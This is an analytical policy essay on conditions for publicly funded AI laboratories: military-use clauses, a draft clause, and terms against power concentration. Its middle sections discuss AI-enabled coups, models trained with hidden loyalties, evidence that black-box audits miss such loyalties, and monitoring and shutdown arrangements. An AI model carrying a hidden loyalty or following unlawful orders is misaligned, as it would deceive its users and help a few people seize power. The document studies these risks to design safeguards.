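Supporters of civil-only funding argue, with good reason, that it helps researchers from rival countries work together. CERN has hosted teams from India and Pakistan and from Iran and the United States, and they probably would not have shared a laboratory that worked for one side's armed forces. When EU governments opened Horizon Europe to dual-use projects, they also wanted to restrict which countries could join them, according to Science|Business' *Governments want to limit participation in dual-use and defence research projects*. Military work also brings secrecy and can make a laboratory a target. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at the German accelerator centre DESY, points out that his laboratory is in the middle of Hamburg. DESY's directors asked in 2024 whether to keep its civilian-only rule, and a petition against dropping it soon followed.

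Military income can also change a laboratory gradually. If it accepts "defensive" work, it will have to argue about each new request, whereas a flat ban is easy for staff to understand and awkward for managers to erode.

The first argument against such a clause is deterrence. Aschbacher notes that Russia attacked the satellite company Viasat before its troops entered Ukraine in 2022, and argues that systems able to survive such attacks discourage them. European governments also trust American protection less than they did. The EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, wants public investment in drones, cyber defence and quantum technologies for strategic autonomy, EUbusiness reports. If the best publicly funded laboratories in democracies refuse to help their armed forces, those forces will buy from somebody else, perhaps a company with fewer scruples, and hostile states will not copy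 the restraint.

Some physicists chose DESY because it does no military work, and they might leave if that changed. But a start-up whose product interests both firefighters and soldiers may go abroad if public funders turn it away. A laboratory that refuses all defence money will also be competing for the part of the budget that governments are less willing to fund. At the Bremen meeting, governments offered €167 million for the observation part of the new security programme, against a request for €100 million, but only about €2.9 billion of the €3.7 billion ESA had sought for human and robotic exploration.

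A civilian-only rule would allow some uses that concentrate power and block some protective ones. Police forces and interior ministries are civilian bodies, so a government could build a system for tracking its opponents without breaking the rule. CERN's wording would also stop a laboratory from protecting a defence ministry's computers, although Bengio's laboratories are supposed to help national-security agencies deploy their defences. A small, open research institute can reasonably adopt a full civilian rule, but for a network like Bengio's, it makes more sense to ban specific dangerous uses, whoever the user is.

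### What "economic dominance" could mean

Almost no research agreements ban economic dominance, and many have the opposite aim. ESA's treaty requires the agency to "improve the world-wide competitiveness of European industry" and to prefer its members' companies. CERN plans to favour AI partnerships that strengthen its member states' competitiveness and sovereignty. Since even CERN promises its members an economic return, a clause that forbids all economic advantage has no chance of being adopted, so the clause has to forbid something narrower.

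EU competition law treats a company as dominant if it can behave to a large extent independently of its competitors and customers. EU courts usually presume dominance when a company has half of the market, and German law does so at 40 per cent. These laws allow a company to be dominant but forbid it to abuse the position, for instance by making customers promise not to buy elsewhere. They also apply to companies and not to countries, so a drafter would have to adapt them.

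| Possible test | What somebody would measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | The laboratory's share of sales in a named market | Somebody has to define the market, and a laboratory could break the rule by having the best product |
| Technical lead | The gap between the funders' best model and everyone else's | Rivals keep their best models secret, and the funders may have joined in order to catch up |
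| Unequal supply | Prices, dates and limits for members and for outsiders | Some countries may be unsafe customers |
| Exclusive contracts | Terms that forbid a customer to use other suppliers | It catches only the crudest way of trapping a customer |
| Power to cut customers off | The notice period, compared with the time a customer needs to switch | The laboratory may have to withdraw a dangerous model at once |
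| Political pressure | Demands that a government links to continued access | Governments can make threats in private |

A cap on market share would do little, although it looks like the most precise option. If share were measured by AI compute, the United States would already exceed any sensible cap when it signed, and the EU would never come near one. A cap on the technical lead would be worse, because it would require a laboratory working on defences against rogue AI to stop once its defences were too far ahead.

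Tests that look at conduct are more useful. A small country's tax office might run on a funded model that it would need 12 months to replace. If the contract lets the laboratory end the service with 30 days' notice, the country faces about 11 months without a working system, which gives the funding governments leverage over its ministers. A 12-month notice period would remove most of that leverage, and anyone can check the notice period by reading the contract.

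A conduct rule would still let a group of countries become very rich from a publicly funded model, but it would make it harder for them to use that position to control others. This seems a fair reading of what Bengio objected to, and governments might sign it.

### A draft clause

The following draft borrows Intelsat's distinction between ordinary and special services. It names acts instead of using adjectives like "peaceful".

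1. The laboratory will not build, adapt or test a system for helping to choose whom or what to attack, for controlling weapons, or for finding or using ways into computers without their owners' permission. While the funding lasts, it will not do this with other money either.
2. Armed forces, police and intelligence agencies may use funded models on the same terms as other customers. The laboratory will adapt a model for them only to detect attacks, block them or repair the damage, and never for anything in paragraph 1.
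3. Nobody may use a funded model for anything in paragraph 1, or to track or obstruct people because of their lawful political activity. Every licence will repeat this. It continues to apply after the funding ends and if the laboratory changes hands.
4. No funder may use access to a funded model to make another country change its policies. The laboratory will not forbid customers to use other suppliers, and it will give 12 months' notice before it ends a service, unless it publishes a safety reason for acting sooner.
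5. The funders can change these terms, or agree on a new interpretation of them, only in a published amendment that all of them sign.

Paragraph 5 is there because of ESA. The paragraph would not stop governments that all want the same change, but they would have to make it openly. The draft does not settle who decides doubtful cases, and that choice may matter more than the wording.

### Trying the clause on three cases

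In the first case, a defence ministry asks the laboratory to adapt a model to find security holes in the ministry's own network. The draft allows this because the owner has given permission and the aim is to block attacks. Paragraphs 1 and 3 forbid then using the same model to find holes in a foreign government's network. The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks would have been a breach.

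A security flaw in widely used free software is a harder case. The laboratory needs no one's permission to study the program, and the flaw exists on both friendly and hostile computers. The ministry could use the laboratory's report to patch its own machines, then keep the flaw secret so that it can use it for spying. To prevent this, the drafters should require the laboratory to tell the program's maintainers at the same time as it tells the ministry.

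The second case is logistics software, such as a route-planning model. An army may use the model on the same terms as a supermarket chain, to deliver food, blood or spare parts, but may not have the laboratory build a special version for moving ammunition under fire. Delivering ammunition does not detect an attack, block it or repair the damage, though officers might argue that well-supplied troops protect people from attack. That kind of argument is how "peaceful" came to include defence at ESA.

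The ordinary version could still help an army invade a neighbouring country, because an invasion requires many lorries. CERN's wording would probably stop the laboratory from supplying that version to the army, even for bringing water to flooded towns. Drafters who trust their governments less than this draft assumes may still prefer CERN's wording.

A drone that picks its own targets is clearly a case of targeting. It is harder to classify a model that reads intercepted messages and ranks buildings by how likely they are to house soldiers, when an officer then chooses from the list. The supplier will call this analysis, but the word "helping" in paragraph 1 extends the ban to it, at least if the list goes to the people who plan strikes rather than to people who plan evacuations, for whom the same ranking is allowed.

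Air defence is the most uncomfortable example. Software that aims interceptors at incoming missiles protects cities, but the draft forbids it because it controls a weapon. A government that has watched Russia bomb Kyiv may refuse to sign for that reason alone. The drafters could add an exception for shooting down missiles and drones, but they would have to limit it carefully because many systems that can do this can also shoot down an airliner.

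## Writing terms that spread control over the models

A laboratory could obey every paragraph of that draft and still let one minister, or its own director, decide who uses its best model and whose orders the model follows. A model that can do the work of a whole ministry gives great power to anyone who alone controls it, even if they never use it to aim a weapon. Funders who want to prevent the concentration of power therefore need terms on who controls a model as well as on how it is used.

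### Three routes to a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a few people might use AI to seize power. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. They argue that a small group or even one person could use such systems to stage a coup in an established democracy.

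One route to concentrated power is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. Even a dictator needs soldiers, tax officials and engineers, who may refuse to cooperate. A leader who replaces them with obedient machines no longer faces that risk. In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson imagines a simple way this could happen, in which a president insists during a crisis with China that military robots must obey the commander-in-chief, as drones always have.

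Another route is a hidden loyalty, where a model appears to serve its users but secretly serves somebody else's interests. The person most likely to create one is an executive at an AI company. He could order the company's AI researchers to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would build it into the generation after that, and so on until an army bought one. If AI does most of the research, he may need no human accomplices.

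Exclusive access requires no tampering with the model. Companies already use new models internally for months before they release them, and once AI speeds up AI research, a few months' lead could be enormous. A head of state with sole access to such a model could use it to plan elections, find gaps in the constitution or break into military computers.

Davidson puts the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, a number he calls "very made up". A funder can want some protection without accepting this estimate, particularly if the protection is cheap.

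### What stopped the troops in Seoul

On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could demand that he lift it. The police blocked the entrances, so some lawmakers climbed over the walls. Yoon ordered the army to break down the doors and drag out the people inside before enough lawmakers had gathered to vote. The troops did not carry out the order, and the assembly voted to lift martial law.

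Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special forces, said that week that he had judged the order to drag out lawmakers "clearly illegal" and defied it, according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, who also had orders to bring them out, told his troops to wait and not to cross the Seogang Bridge, according to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*.

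Both men look less heroic now. *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Kwak to nine years in prison for his part in the insurrection and four other commanders to between 10 and 18 years. According to 최 (2026), in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*, the judges found that Kwak had taken the leading role in sending special forces to the assembly and obstructing the vote, but gave him credit for helping investigators. Prosecutors indicted Cho in August. His lawyers say that he thought the deployment was a counter-terrorism drill and held his troops back on purpose. An earlier special prosecutor had seen his conduct as passive or as a refusal and had not charged him, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*.

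The army seems to have resisted more by acting slowly than by openly refusing orders. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon in April 2025, wrote that the assembly could vote so quickly only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties by the military and police" (unofficial translation in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025). A machine that carries out every order immediately would remove this check, even if nobody designed it for a coup.

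Training machines to do nothing when in doubt would not fully replace the soldiers either, because it helps whoever moves first. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a plotter might succeed with 10 per cent of the forces if the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

### Saying whom the model obeys

The model specification is the obvious place to rule out open loyalty to one leader, because it sets out whose instructions a model follows and the developer trains the model on it. A funding condition could say:

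*The laboratory will publish the specification of every model it supplies. Nobody may instruct or retrain a funded model to serve a person, party or company against the lawful purposes of the institution that uses it.*

The specification also has to rank the authorities a model must obey. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. The same problem could arise in a civilian ministry if the minister told the model to ignore a court.

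The words "or retrain" are included because a laboratory could publish a good specification for its public model and supply a ministry with a version that follows different rules. A ministry that holds the weights could also make such a version itself. For military models, Forethought would allow the laboratory to redact parts of the published specification, as long as several institutions, including legislators from every major party, see the full text.

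Somebody still has to interpret the specification in doubtful cases. If the model guesses what the writers meant, the writers gain power that nobody else can see. If it follows a committee's rulings, the committee could put itself in charge by issuing a ruling. If it relies on its own reading, it may act on a loophole that nobody noticed. Forethought does not solve this problem but recommends testing models on a vast number of unusual cases before deployment.

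On the night of martial law in Seoul, for example, the defence minister told the counterintelligence command to find out where 14 people were, in case it had to arrest them. A model given this task would handle it as routine police work unless it detected that the 14 included the speaker of the assembly and the leaders of several parties.

A short list of forbidden acts would make some of these cases easier. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens. Drafters could add that no funded model may help stop a legislature from meeting or an election commission from counting votes. Such a rule would have applied in Seoul whether or not the martial law decree was valid.

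Generals reasonably object that a weapon that judges its orders may fail in battle. They could instead put junior officers in charge of small groups of machines, so that anyone who wanted a large force would have to persuade many people. That would be slower than central control but would keep roughly the check that worked in Seoul.

### Law-following AI

A specification could also make the law the highest authority. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Law-Following AI* for AI agents, by which they mean systems that do computer work as well as human experts. Such an agent would be loyal to the people it works for but would refuse to break the law for them. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny.

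The case for law-following AI is strongest in government work. Officials who break the law often escape punishment through legal immunity or a pardon, but fear of prison or disgrace still restrains many of them. AI agents have no such fear by default, so O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, favour designing them to follow the law from the start. They prefer the law to moral principles because democratic legislatures enact it and courts can settle disputes about it.

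The full proposal would also change the law so that an AI agent could have legal duties without the rights of a legal person. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, calls this idea the proposal's central innovation. Even without that reform, a funding agreement can require the laboratory to train its agents to refuse illegal orders.

This term would be easier to negotiate than the exclusions Anthropic wanted. A defence ministry that asks for "all lawful use" has accepted that it may not use the model unlawfully, so it can hardly object in principle to a model that refuses only unlawful orders. But it would probably argue that its own lawyers should decide what is lawful. The appeals ruling against Anthropic also suggests that American judges might let the ministry treat such a model as a security risk.

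Several questions remain open:

- **How strictly should the agent obey?** People resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules. An agent that refused to plan an ambulance's route because it broke a parking rule would be useless. Drafters could limit the term to constitutional and criminal law, which would still leave plenty of doubtful cases.
- **Should it follow the text of a law or its purpose?** Davidson thinks that an army of robots loyal only to the president would violate the intention of the US constitution but is not confident that the text forbids it. He suggests that an agent could predict how the supreme court would rule if the judges acted in good faith. South Korea's Constitutional Court took until April to rule on what Yoon had done in December, and an agent at the assembly would have had minutes.
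- **Whose law counts?** A model that five governments fund will work under at least five legal systems. An agent that passes a test of German law may do badly in Canada.
- **What if the law is bad?** As with "all lawful use", a ruling party could legalise surveillance of its opponents, and a law-following agent would then help. Davidson's interviewer, Daniel Filan, also points out that American independence began with lawbreaking, and Davidson grants that it may be good that people can sometimes act illegally. An automated army would have an answer to the next such crisis built into it, whether or not anyone had thought about the question.

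Putting a hidden loyalty into a model may not be a crime under current law, so Forethought wants a separate ban on it.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want proof that agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before a government gives them any power. Models have become better at legal reasoning. According to a workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and OpenAI's o3 later earned several A+ grades. But these exams test knowledge of the law, and a funder needs to know whether a model will refuse a minister who presses it to act unlawfully.

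### Looking for hidden loyalties

A published specification doesn't protect the public if the developer has trained the model to break it for one person. The agreement therefore has to give independent auditors access to the model's inner workings, its training data, the code behind both and a record of who changed what. Companies would rather let outsiders question the finished model, but Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that such audits missed loyalties planted in small models when the auditors didn't know whom the model served, and caught few when they did. Checks of the training data did better. If a drafter has to choose between more days of testing and access to the data, access is probably more useful.

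Laboratories will object that their data and code are trade secrets. If a company refuses to give outsiders full access, Forethought proposes giving full access to an internal team and less to outsiders. A funder has less reason to accept this compromise, since it can make full access for outsiders a condition of the first payment.

The choice of auditor matters as much. If a government appoints the auditors by itself, it can pick people who will overlook a model's loyalty to that government. Several funders could choose the auditors together, or a rival laboratory could do the audit. Davidson proposes that two laboratories train their systems separately and have the systems audit each other, because a hidden loyalty in one is little reason to expect the same loyalty in the other. If one laboratory is far ahead, outsiders may lack the skill to audit it, and its own AI auditors may share the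 loyalty they are meant to detect.

It is easier to check whether a laboratory has made tampering difficult. The agreement can require different teams to control different stages of development and at least two people to approve every change to the code. The laboratory can also take a digital fingerprint of the finished weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters them, and store it with several institutions. A matching fingerprint proves that the weights are the ones the auditors saw, but not that they were free of tampering at that point.

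### Access for several institutions and suppliers

The remedy for exclusive access is to let more people use the strongest models, but how many people should have access depends on what the models can do. Forethought proposes sharing general planning and strategy abilities widely, including with opposition parties. People who protect critical computer systems would get access to hacking abilities first. The laboratory's staff and auditors would share access to its best models for AI research, and several government bodies would oversee any military research.

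A funding agreement can name the institutions that get access, such as the legislature, a national AI safety institute and a few universities. It should also specify which model they get, when, and how much compute comes with it. Suppose 12 institutions and the prime minister's office all get the same model, but each institution gets 1 per cent of the laboratory's compute and the office gets the other 88 per cent. The office can then run 88 copies of the model for every one that an institution runs.

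Giving more users access could lead to more leaks and misuse. Forethought accepts this for dangerous abilities but argues that giving access to several trusted institutions that monitor each other keeps both risks fairly low. Denying everybody access to a dangerous model works only if nobody can bypass the restriction, because a person who did would have exclusive access.

Having several suppliers can also protect against hidden loyalties, depending on how the buyer uses them. Suppose each supplier of military robots independently has a 10 per cent chance of having been compromised. An army that buys from one supplier faces a 10 per cent risk. If it buys half its robots from each of two suppliers, and half would be enough for a coup, the risk rises to 19 per cent, because either supplier's robots could carry one out. Davidson suggests an arrangement in which one company's AI controls each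 robot and another company's AI can shut it down. A coup would then require both companies to be compromised, which has a 1 per cent chance, and to serve the same person.

These figures assume the suppliers are independent. If both used the same laboratory's AI to write their software, one hidden loyalty could reach every robot, and the risk might be close to 10 per cent again. A term that only requires "at least two suppliers" could therefore leave the risk unchanged or even increase it.

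The same reasoning favours Bengio's network of laboratories over one large joint project. Davidson thinks a very carefully designed central project could be safer than today's arrangements, because companies now face so few constraints, but he expects several regulated projects to be safer still. If governments build a single project, Forethought wants several organisations to be able to sell access to its models. The member states could also split the keys to the weights or share a shut-off switch, though this depends on how they vote.

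### Who owns the weights

The owner of the weights decides who may use them, unless the agreement says otherwise. If the laboratory owns them, its directors hold that power. Ownership by one government would create the concentration of power that the project was meant to prevent. If the funders own the weights jointly, or an independent trust owns them, no single member can sell the model or take it away, though urgent repairs may take longer.

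The terms of a model's licence can matter more than who owns the model. A funder with its own copy can run it without the laboratory's supervision. If the licence also lets the funder retrain that copy, the funder has almost everything an owner has, because retraining can remove the limits in the specification. A cautious licence would give no funder exclusive rights, forbid funders from retraining the model or passing on its weights, and bind anyone who later bought the laboratory.

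Drafters of terms that spread control over the models have to explicitly rule out changes made by the government alone, because Intel's agreement with the US government allows some changes of this kind. Even then, a legislature may override the agreement. Forethought is therefore too optimistic in hoping that such terms will last because a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own.

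Open release means the laboratory publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, so nobody has to decide who gets a licence. It immediately ends exclusive access to that model. A minister cannot cut off a foreign hospital that has its own copy, and researchers anywhere can search the weights for hidden loyalties, although they would also need the training data to do it properly.

Open release would also give the models to people who want to build weapons. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, fears both that a handful of giant companies will absorb much of the economy and that the ability to make destructive technologies will spread. He would avoid choosing between these risks by not building smarter-than-human general AI. Davidson worries more about coups than about terrorists, because many people want power and very few want to kill everyone, and because society can use AI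 to prepare defences against biological attacks. But he accepts that governments may have to prevent open release past a certain point.

Publishing a model's weights also spreads less power than supporters of openness hope. A university that downloads a frontier model cannot run nearly as many copies as a government with its own data centres, and most of the world's AI compute is American. A laboratory cannot take back weights once it has published them. Paragraph 3 of the draft clause forbids anyone to use a funded model for attacks or political persecution, but a laboratory cannot enforce that against strangers who have the weights, so drafters have to choose between open weights and a purpose clause that works.

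They can make that choice model by model. The laboratory could publish weaker models once outside testers find that the models give no serious help with weapons or hacking, and share the strongest ones only with the named institutions. The agreement should set a date for each decision so that the laboratory can't postpone publication indefinitely.

### What an inspector can test now

| Term | What an inspector can check today | What remains uncertain |
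|---|---|---|
| A specification without loyalty to a person or party | The text, the version each customer received, and how often the model breaks the rules in tests | Its behaviour in a crisis that no tester imagined |
| Obedience to the law | Whether it refuses plainly illegal orders under a given country's law | Disputed laws, and orders from rival authorities |
| No hidden loyalties | Whether auditors got the data and code, who approved changes, and whether the fingerprint matches | Whether the model has a hidden loyalty |
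| Access for several institutions | Which model each one used, when, and with how much compute | Whether the laboratory has a stronger model that it has not disclosed |
| Independent suppliers | The contracts, and which AI systems each supplier used for development | Whether the suppliers share a flaw that nobody has found |
| Limits on licences and ownership | The contracts and the list of authorised copies | What a government does with a copy on a secret network |

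A funder can tie payments to the items in the middle column. It should not pay a laboratory for a certificate that a model has no hidden loyalties, because no auditor can honestly give one yet. Officials might also rely on the certificate when they decide where to use the model. Until auditing improves, the agreement should assume that some loyalties will go undetected and forbid any institution to give a funded model sole control of weapons, an election count or a parliament's computers.

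## Choosing which governments join and what they rule out together

A government that signs these terms alone can drop them after the next election. Bengio wants several democracies to sign together, so that none can change the terms by itself. How much this helps depends on who signs. Some groups will rule out an aim that each member might have pursued on its own, while others will pursue it jointly with a bigger budget.

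### Why a group may refuse what one government wants

Suppose five governments fund a laboratory in equal shares (all figures are invented). One of them wants a version of the laboratory's model that can break into foreign computers. It values this at €500 million, but each of the other four expects to lose €200 million, because its own ministries could be the next target. The first government would order the work if it were paying alone, but it has to persuade four governments that together expect to lose €800 million, so it will probably fail.

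The same fear gives each member a reason to insist on checks. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that a joint project would have to tell its members when a large training run will start, how long it will last, and how much compute and what data it will use. A government could hide such a run more easily in its own project. A government would also struggle to persuade its allies to launch a surprise attack without anyone else finding out. Abecassis and colleagues similarly argue that a state that owns a finished model outright can withhold it from everyone else, but that a group of states with different interests would find it harder to keep doing so.

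Joining a project does not guarantee a say in it. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Once they had handed over most of what the United States needed, it excluded them from decisions and refused to share the bomb after the war. A government that wants lasting influence should spread its contribution over the life of the project, for instance by paying annually and keeping some of the compute on its own territory.

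### When the members want the same thing

Suppose the model would break into computers in a country outside the group. Each of the five members gains €100 million and the outsider loses €2 billion. All five will agree to the break-in because none of them has to count the outsider's loss.

Allied democracies will often share security aims, since they tend to have the same rivals. The European Space Agency's members had no trouble agreeing on defence work once they all feared Russia. Allies can also share economic aims. Five countries that now buy their AI from the United States might all like to sell it instead, on terms that make it hard for smaller customers to leave.

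A government's domestic opponents are outsiders too. Several members' interior ministries might want a model that reads protesters' messages, and a member that dislikes the idea may still accept an exception for it in return for an exception of its own. Governments trade favours like this in most treaty negotiations, and these trades can eliminate a ban even if no single exception had majority support.

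For each exclusion, a drafter should ask which member the forbidden use would hurt. If it would hurt none of them, the exclusion depends on the members' goodwill. Canada and Germany would each object if the other used LawZero's models to gain power over it, but neither has an obvious reason to object to their use against a third country. If Kenya joined, it would dislike contracts that trap customers, because it expects to buy AI. China would object to uses against China, but if it joined, the other members would have to trust it with the research.

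### Six designs

The published designs for joint projects differ most in whom they admit. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a mainly European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Abecassis and colleagues want a partnership of mid-sized powers, and Belfield wants an American-led alliance. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, describes a civilian project that would eventually include every country.

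Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis go furthest in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), where they propose making it illegal for anyone outside the consortium to develop advanced AI. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out a model in which companies do the work and people and governments all over the world can buy shares in them.

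| Design | Members | Money | Military use | Who holds the models | Rival projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petropoulos and colleagues | EU and EEA countries, the UK, Switzerland and Canada | €30–35 billion over three years | Allowed if defensive, in a secure section | The institution, which publishes, licenses or hosts them depending on the risk | Carry on |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Mid-sized powers, without the US or China | No total, but they count on over €20 billion of EU commitments | Allowed, and a stated benefit | The founders decide, probably through licences | Carry on |
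| Belfield | The US, its allies and leading companies | Possibly hundreds of billions of dollars | No exclusion | A site in the US, perhaps with copies for licensed bodies in member countries | Get the best chips later, or not at all |
| Brundage | The US and its partners first, then everyone | No figure, as members add compute in steps | Excluded, though he is unsure | The project, which gives others remote access or weaker versions | Small ones carry on, and members watch for secret large ones |
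| Hausenloy and colleagues | Any country that signs | No figure | No clause | One highly secure facility | Illegal above a compute limit |
| Bostrom | Shareholders worldwide, under one host government | Share sales, perhaps with subsidies | Up to the company and the host's laws | The company | Compete, or face obstacles from the host |

Only Brundage starts from a civilian-only rule, and he calls military use one of the hardest parts of his plan. He might instead let the project do defensive military work and share the results widely, so that nobody gains an offensive advantage. None of the other designs, including the one Bengio co-wrote, contains the ban on military dominance that he asked for in 2023.

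### Europe and the mid-sized powers

The European proposal has the most detailed budget. *CERN for AI*, the think tank's earlier report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, puts the cost at about €31.5 billion over three years. Chips would take €13 billion, the connections between them €5 billion, and buildings and cooling €6.5 billion. Another €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff, and the rest would cover energy and other running costs. Horizon Europe's entire budget is a little over €95 billion for seven years, so national governments, companies and perhaps joint borrowing would have to supply much of the money.

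American companies may be too far ahead to catch. Juijn and colleagues designed the budget to match the leading companies' computing infrastructure by 2026, and prices have risen since. At the cost Abecassis and colleagues expect in 2028, the hardware money would buy roughly one leading cluster and leave little to replace it.

Juijn and colleagues reply that Europe should back three to ten research programmes that companies neglect, such as work on AI systems with mathematical limits on what they can do, instead of copying the Americans. If the programmes fail, they say, the institution can rent out its chips to recover some of the money. Petropoulos and colleagues add that the Chinese company DeepSeek got good results with relatively few resources. This is a decent answer for a laboratory that studies safety, but it is less convincing for Bengio's laboratories, which would have to keep up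 with rogue systems.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that mid-sized powers shouldn't rely on downloading models that others publish. They expect security agencies in the United States and China to stop the release of the strongest ones, which would leave everyone else with weaker AI throughout the economy. They are optimistic about finding staff, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in other countries. But this count includes people who moved to California years ago and may not want to return.

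Chips are a bigger problem for their plan. Abecassis and colleagues accept that AI compute in practice relies on American chips, so the United States could stall the partnership by refusing to sell them. They suggest investing in semiconductors at the same time, and hope that capable AI will speed up that work. Even so, the partnership would rely on the US government for its first years, which it was meant to avoid.

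Both groups also want an advantage over outsiders. Petropoulos and colleagues require their institution to improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one". Abecassis and colleagues promise members stronger armed forces and privileged access to the models for their domestic firms. These advantages fall short of dominance, so a narrow ban on dominance would allow them. However, almost every proposed member would share these aims, so few would have a reason to enforce the boundary between advantage and dominance.

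Petropoulos and colleagues would admit more countries by creating tiers of membership. Full members would vote and see the sensitive research, while partial members would pay less and join only the less sensitive work. An existing member would sponsor each applicant, and the others could suspend or expel a member for serious misconduct, such as passing on technology without permission. The tiers are good for security, but they weaken the mutual suspicion that makes a group useful, because the countries most likely to object to a shared aim would probably be partial members, who could not vote or see the sensitive research.

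### Projects under American leadership

Belfield models his partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay different amounts and get different levels of technology, contracts and priority in return. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. Belfield thinks the US government would never risk being outvoted, so it would make the decisions after notifying or consulting the allies.

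Belfield argues that an ally would pay for a project it does not control because it could always leave and take something valuable with it. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip factories need, Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and Canada and France have cheap electricity. Together, the allies might build a project of their own, but Belfield doubts that the East Asian allies would do so, since they rely on the United States for protection against China.

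He wrote this in 2024, and the events of 2026 make his answer look weaker. The US order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's models did not exempt allies. A government that will cut off a private company's customers might well cut off junior partners in a project on its own soil. An ally that joins should at least ask for a copy of the weights in its own country, which Belfield's plan permits. Licensed bodies would hold the copies, and inspectors would check that nobody shared them or gave them dangerous abilities.

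Brundage also wants the United States to lead at first, but with a different aim. His project would improve the security of chips and data centres, then work on safety, and only after that pool its members' resources to build much stronger AI. He would bring in China fairly early because it is strong in AI and because Taiwan is so important to the chip supply.

Rivals have good reason not to trust such a plan. A government that puts its best researchers and chips into a joint project could find that the other side has held its own back. Brundage proposes small steps: one company contributes 1 per cent of its compute, another does the same, and the first then raises its share to 3 per cent. Members could also sign commitments that take effect only once enough others have signed. Governments could agree on bans in the same way. A ban on building hacking tools, for example, might take effect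 when the sixth government ratifies it, so that no government has to give up the tools first.

Small steps limit what a member can lose early on, but they help less near the end, when the project is far ahead and a government that seized it would gain the most.

### The monopoly problem

Brundage wants the project to have a large lead, so that it can slow down when safety requires it. Belfield would create that lead by giving the project priority access to the best chips, which could leave it without rivals at the frontier. A joint laboratory that governments set up to prevent power concentration could then become the most powerful organisation in the field.

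Belfield replies that power is already concentrated, that rising costs will shrink the number of developers anyway, and that a monopoly under one company or one state would be worse. Two years later, several American companies are still competing at the frontier, so costs alone have not yet produced a monopoly. His comparison with a single state is stronger, but it holds only if the allies have real influence, which his plan does not guarantee.

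Brundage would keep the technology in one place but share the decisions about it more widely. The public and governments would help decide how the AI should behave and how much risk to accept. More people would have to approve the most important decisions, and citizens chosen at random might make some of them. He points out that electricity companies are often monopolies too, and that governments make them serve everyone. But an electricity company has a regulator above it that can fine it or force it to change. A project run jointly by the world's most powerful governments has no authority above it, and the country with the data centres can always send in troops.

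Hausenloy and colleagues accept the monopoly and try to make it safe. Their proposed laboratory would be the only place allowed to train a model with more than about 10²⁴ calculations. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took around 20 times that many, so the ban would cover models that are now years old. Cloud companies would have to block larger training runs, and countries that refused to sign would lose access to advanced chips. The laboratory would begin with narrow scientific systems, such as ones for finding medicines, and share the results with every signatory.

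Because the United States and China would both be members, neither would let the other use the laboratory for military dominance. In this respect, MAGIC has the best membership of the six. It would also do the most damage if the safeguards failed, because no other laboratory could compete with it. The staff would work in separate groups and could go to prison for revealing secrets, which would protect the models from theft but also make it hard for the public to learn about abuse.

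The ban is the least plausible part. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside political feasibility, though they imagine the United States and a few other countries passing national bans that later grow into a treaty. That was ambitious in 2023, and a ban would now close the main business of companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. The limit would also have to fall as researchers learned to train capable models with less compute, and each reduction would affect more companies.

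Hausenloy and colleagues mention a milder version, close to Bengio's network, with fewer than ten coordinated laboratories that each have their own scientific direction. Several laboratories would be harder to secure than a single site, but a government that captured one would still face the others. For anyone mainly concerned about power concentration, that protection seems worth the extra difficulty.

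### Shareholders instead of member states

Bostrom doubts that governments will agree on a new international body in time, so he bases his proposal on company law. In his main example, a listed American company develops AGI, and foreign investors, including rival governments, can buy shares. He suggests a cap of perhaps 20 per cent per country. The US government would still regulate the company, but it would promise not to nationalise it, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Bostrom hopes that rich and powerful shareholders around the world would defend these promises out of self-interest.

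Bostrom also argues that global share ownership would be fairer than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people own a project equally and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are about 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project they all owned equally would score 0.96. Bostrom estimates that global share ownership would score 0.90 to 0.92, which is slightly less unequal.

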